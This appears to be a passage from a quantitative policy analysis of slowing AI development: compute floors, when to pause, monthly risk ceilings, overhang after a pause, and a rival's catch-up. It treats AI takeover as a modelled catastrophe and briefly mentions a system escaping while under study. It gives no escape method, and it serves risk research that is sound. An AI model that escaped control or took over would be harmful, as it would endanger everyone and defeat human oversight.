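On Gan's 18-month path, compute floors that cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute add about 15 months. About 14 of these come before the halfway point of the capability index, including 12 in the first quarter. The upper half takes four months instead of three, and the step from F = 0.5 to F = 0.6 takes 1.3 months instead of 0.9.

The floors slow research less over time because compute keeps doubling every six months. A company under the floors reaches the midpoint 14 months late, with about five times as many chips as it would have had there at full speed. It uses 5 percent of them for research instead of 50 percent, so it has about half the research compute it would have had at full speed. Research at the midpoint therefore runs at about 71 percent of full speed, compared with 32 percent when the floors began.

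This table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows that starting the same floors later gains fewer months in total but more in the upper half.

| Month in which the floors start | Months gained in total | Months spent in the upper half of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 2.9 |
| 0 | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

The nine-month research-model lag gains 7.6 months, only half as many as floors that start on the first day, but about three of those months fall in the upper half.

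### The case for slowing late and the case for starting early

The AI Futures Project considers the timing of these months a drawback of its own proposal for compute floors. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance, so it would prefer the caps on assessed risk described earlier once regulators are ready to enforce them. Assessors would estimate a company's risk over a specific future period, and the regulator would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. A company would have to slow down only when its risk came close to the limit. It could also reduce the risk in other ways, such as by switching to safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute.

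In the AI Futures Project's example, each company must keep its existential risk below 1 percent per month. The figure assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, that the assessments reduce this to about 40 percent, and that three companies share the remaining risk. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve.

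Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are harder to abuse in this way because they apply equally to every company. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund research that pays off only years later.

A government that plans to slow down late may change its mind or fail to recognise the danger in time. The AI Futures Project adds that an early slowdown sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. If companies cannot yet protect their models, slowing down early also means that rivals can only steal weaker ones. Carlsmith likewise supports "building the brakes", or making a slowdown possible before strong evidence shows that one is necessary.

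Early months are especially useful when institutions react slowly. In the earlier example, a danger sign at the Automated Coder took 13 months to reach the public, which left five months at full speed. If the floors were already in force when the sign appeared, 20 months would remain and capability would be only about 0.08.

### Why a pause stops only one source of danger

Gan separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. The chance of catastrophe at any moment, expressed as a monthly rate, is

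hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of a model at capability F, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard.

During a pause, dF/dt is zero, so the step hazard disappears, but the existing model can still cause a catastrophe. Slower development spreads the same step hazard over more months and adds state hazard. A slowdown therefore helps mainly through the safety research people do in the meantime.

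For a short pause, Gan calculates the net benefit per month as

hazard saved = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model the company already has. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. At the Automated Coder, a month's pause lowers the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. At the midpoint it lowers it by 0.086 × 1.04 − 0.053 = 0.036, less than a third as much. After month 15.9 the result is negative because waiting adds more hazard than the research removes.

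These figures assume that the company keeps using 5 percent of its compute for safety research and later resumes the same path. If it moves the compute it uses for capability research to safety research during the pause, pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, pausing helps only until month 14.8. Gan also assumes that the strongest model stays in use. Withdrawing it would reduce w, so a later pause might still be worthwhile.

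The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion about timing because it expects safety research to become more productive as models improve. In Gan's main scenario, research is equally productive throughout, and everything people learn about early models still protects against later ones. A 12-month pause with extra safety research therefore works best at the Automated Coder milestone, where it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

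Gan also varies these assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, the best starting date does not change. If half of the early knowledge loses its value instead, the best date moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, when capability is still only about 0.18, and the probability falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Nobody knows how much more productive research will become, and a much larger increase than threefold could favour a later pause. Early safety research also has to use fewer chips and weaker models, as Gan notes in a companion paper on who should pay for it.

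### What a monthly risk limit would require

In Gan's scenario, the risk ceiling is about 1.6 percent per company per month, or 4.92 percent for three companies together, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the monthly risk stays below this ceiling until month 13.1.

To comply, companies would need to learn far more about safety during takeoff. Without that knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. Gan estimates that each halving would take 2.9 months if companies spent all their compute on safety research, so compliance would take at least 17.2 months. A regulator has 30 months available, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months a rival would need to catch up.

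The margin is smaller than it looks, because a company that spent 17.2 months entirely on safety could not develop the final model during that time. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time would rise to more than 34 months, and no policy could both stay under the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline. This becomes impossible once productivity falls below 57 percent of the assumed value.

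Gan also constructs a policy that works as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. Companies spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow their original development schedule a year late. Their compute has quadrupled by then, so they need only an eighth of it for capability research and can use the rest for safety. At 69 percent of the assumed productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers would receive no service until month 30. Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value.

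Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, in which risk assessments lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats the assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause with no growth in compute, and calculates that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 17.2-month figure therefore depends on another group's illustration and on his interpretation of it. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive, but this does not give a regulator a number to use.

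Under a ceiling on risk, the length of the delay depends on how productive the research is, which has not been measured. Gan's version of the rule delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Under compute floors, the delay is fixed, and the research's productivity affects how much danger remains. A lower initial risk would not make the ceiling easier to meet if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion.

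A monthly limit also lets a lot of risk accumulate. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77 percent. Gan's simulated policies stay well below this because they reach the ceiling only near the end. A cap on the total hazard would limit the probability directly.

### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for moving quickly until a highly capable system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, which is a reason against any delay.

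Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is complete, because researchers can then test it directly and use it in their work. In his model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, fast progress continues for about another year, and then returns diminish. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, it's worth speeding up earlier development to reach this productive stage sooner. He would also have developers launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing.

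A longer pause would be easier to justify if the calculation included future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. A late pause is safer in Bostrom's model than in Gan's, because Bostrom places the risk of AI catastrophe at launch. In Gan's model, a company that stopped just before the end of takeoff and kept using its strongest AI would face a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe in the following month. A short, late pause therefore makes sense only if the developer can study the system without letting it escape or cause harm.

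Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects an early slowdown to make later ones easier. Neither offers direct evidence for its prediction. Development could also continue during a pause, either in secret or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight. Poor regulation might create paperwork that slowed useful applications without reducing the main risks. A temporary moratorium could also become permanent.

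### What happens when a slowdown ends

During a pause, unused compute and new ideas can accumulate into an overhang that speeds up progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple views of what happens after a pause. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a 12-month pause delays every later capability by 12 months, or companies might quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

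The next table applies both views, and Gan's equations, to an early and a late pause.

| What happens after a 12-month pause | Months from restart to end of takeoff, pause in months 0–12 | Months from restart to end of takeoff, pause in months 15–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at its old rate | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Gan's path, with compute growing during the pause | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Capability jumps to where it would have been | 6.0 | 0 |

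In the late case, a company that never paused would have completed takeoff in month 18, so under the catch-up view the paused company jumps straight to the end. People would have a year to study models near the midpoint, but little or no time to study stronger ones before takeoff ended.

AI Impacts takes a position between the two views. A company probably can't make up for all the lost time, because it learns how to do a very large training run from earlier, smaller ones. New models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, which support further progress. An overhang is dangerous only if companies can catch up and the restriction ends suddenly. Regulators could reduce the danger by raising a compute limit gradually instead of letting it expire.

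The two views also differ on how a pause affects a company's lead. If the company resumes at its old rate and its rivals never stopped, its lead shrinks for as long as it is paused, but if it can catch up quickly, it may recover much of the loss.

In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can reduce the danger. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a comparatively safe model and later spends less time at each dangerous capability level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because waiting is more dangerous by then.

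This result assumes that a given advance carries no more risk when it happens faster. If sudden jumps are disproportionately dangerous, an overhang could make even an early pause harmful. AI Impacts considers fast progress near dangerous capability levels bad because time near those levels is especially valuable for safety research. Carlsmith adds that society would have had less chance to adapt to the accumulated advances.

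### Combining measures

The combined gain from several measures can be less than the sum of their separate gains, about equal to it, or far more. The table gives one example of each, calculated from Gan's equations. All measures start at the Automated Coder except where noted.

| Combination | Sum of the separate gains, months | Gain when combined, months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt, then compute floors | 17.5 | 16.2 |
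| Compute floors and nine-month research-model lag | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Tenfold cut in research compute and a freeze | 28.8 | 82.1 |

If the floors apply from the first day, a six-month halt adds only about one month to their gain, because the floors would already have removed most of the research during those six months. The floors and the lag act on different inputs to research, and in this example their combined gain is almost the sum of their separate gains. The freeze prevents compute growth from gradually offsetting the tenfold cut.

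A rival can make some of these months unusable. Suppose the US introduces compute floors at the Automated Coder and China does not slow down. The floors would delay the end of takeoff by 15.1 months. Gan's paper on risk ceilings limits the delay of any milestone to 12 months, because a rival would need about that long to catch up with a leader that had halted. Under this limit, 12 of the 15.1 months are usable.

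The US would have used up the full year by month 23, when capability was only about 0.24. To avoid falling further behind its original schedule, it would then have to let companies raise capability research from 5 to 12.5 percent of their compute. They would pass through the upper half of the index in 2.9 months, the same as without the floors. The rival would therefore take away the latest of the months that the floors would have gained.

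Floors that started in month 12 would fit within the 12-month limit. They would delay the end of takeoff by 8.5 months and give people 6.2 months in the upper half, provided the government recognised the danger and acted in time. If the public took 13 months to learn of a sign that appeared at the Automated Coder, floors that started on the first day would leave 17 months under the same limit, instead of the 20 calculated without a rival.

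The 12-month limit is for a complete halt, so it may be too strict for floors, which would let companies keep advancing. With the 16-fold compute gap discussed earlier, the US would stay just ahead under the floors, but the limit would matter more if the gap were smaller.

Better security could make almost all of the delay usable. In Gan's separate model of a leader and its rival, halving diffusion raises the rival's catch-up time to 14.9 months, nearly as long as the 15.1-month delay. If the US also introduced the research-model lag, the total delay would be 22.6 months, which again exceeds the catch-up time. An agreement that bound China to similar restrictions could make the longer delay usable, as long as both countries complied and could still respond to cheating in time.
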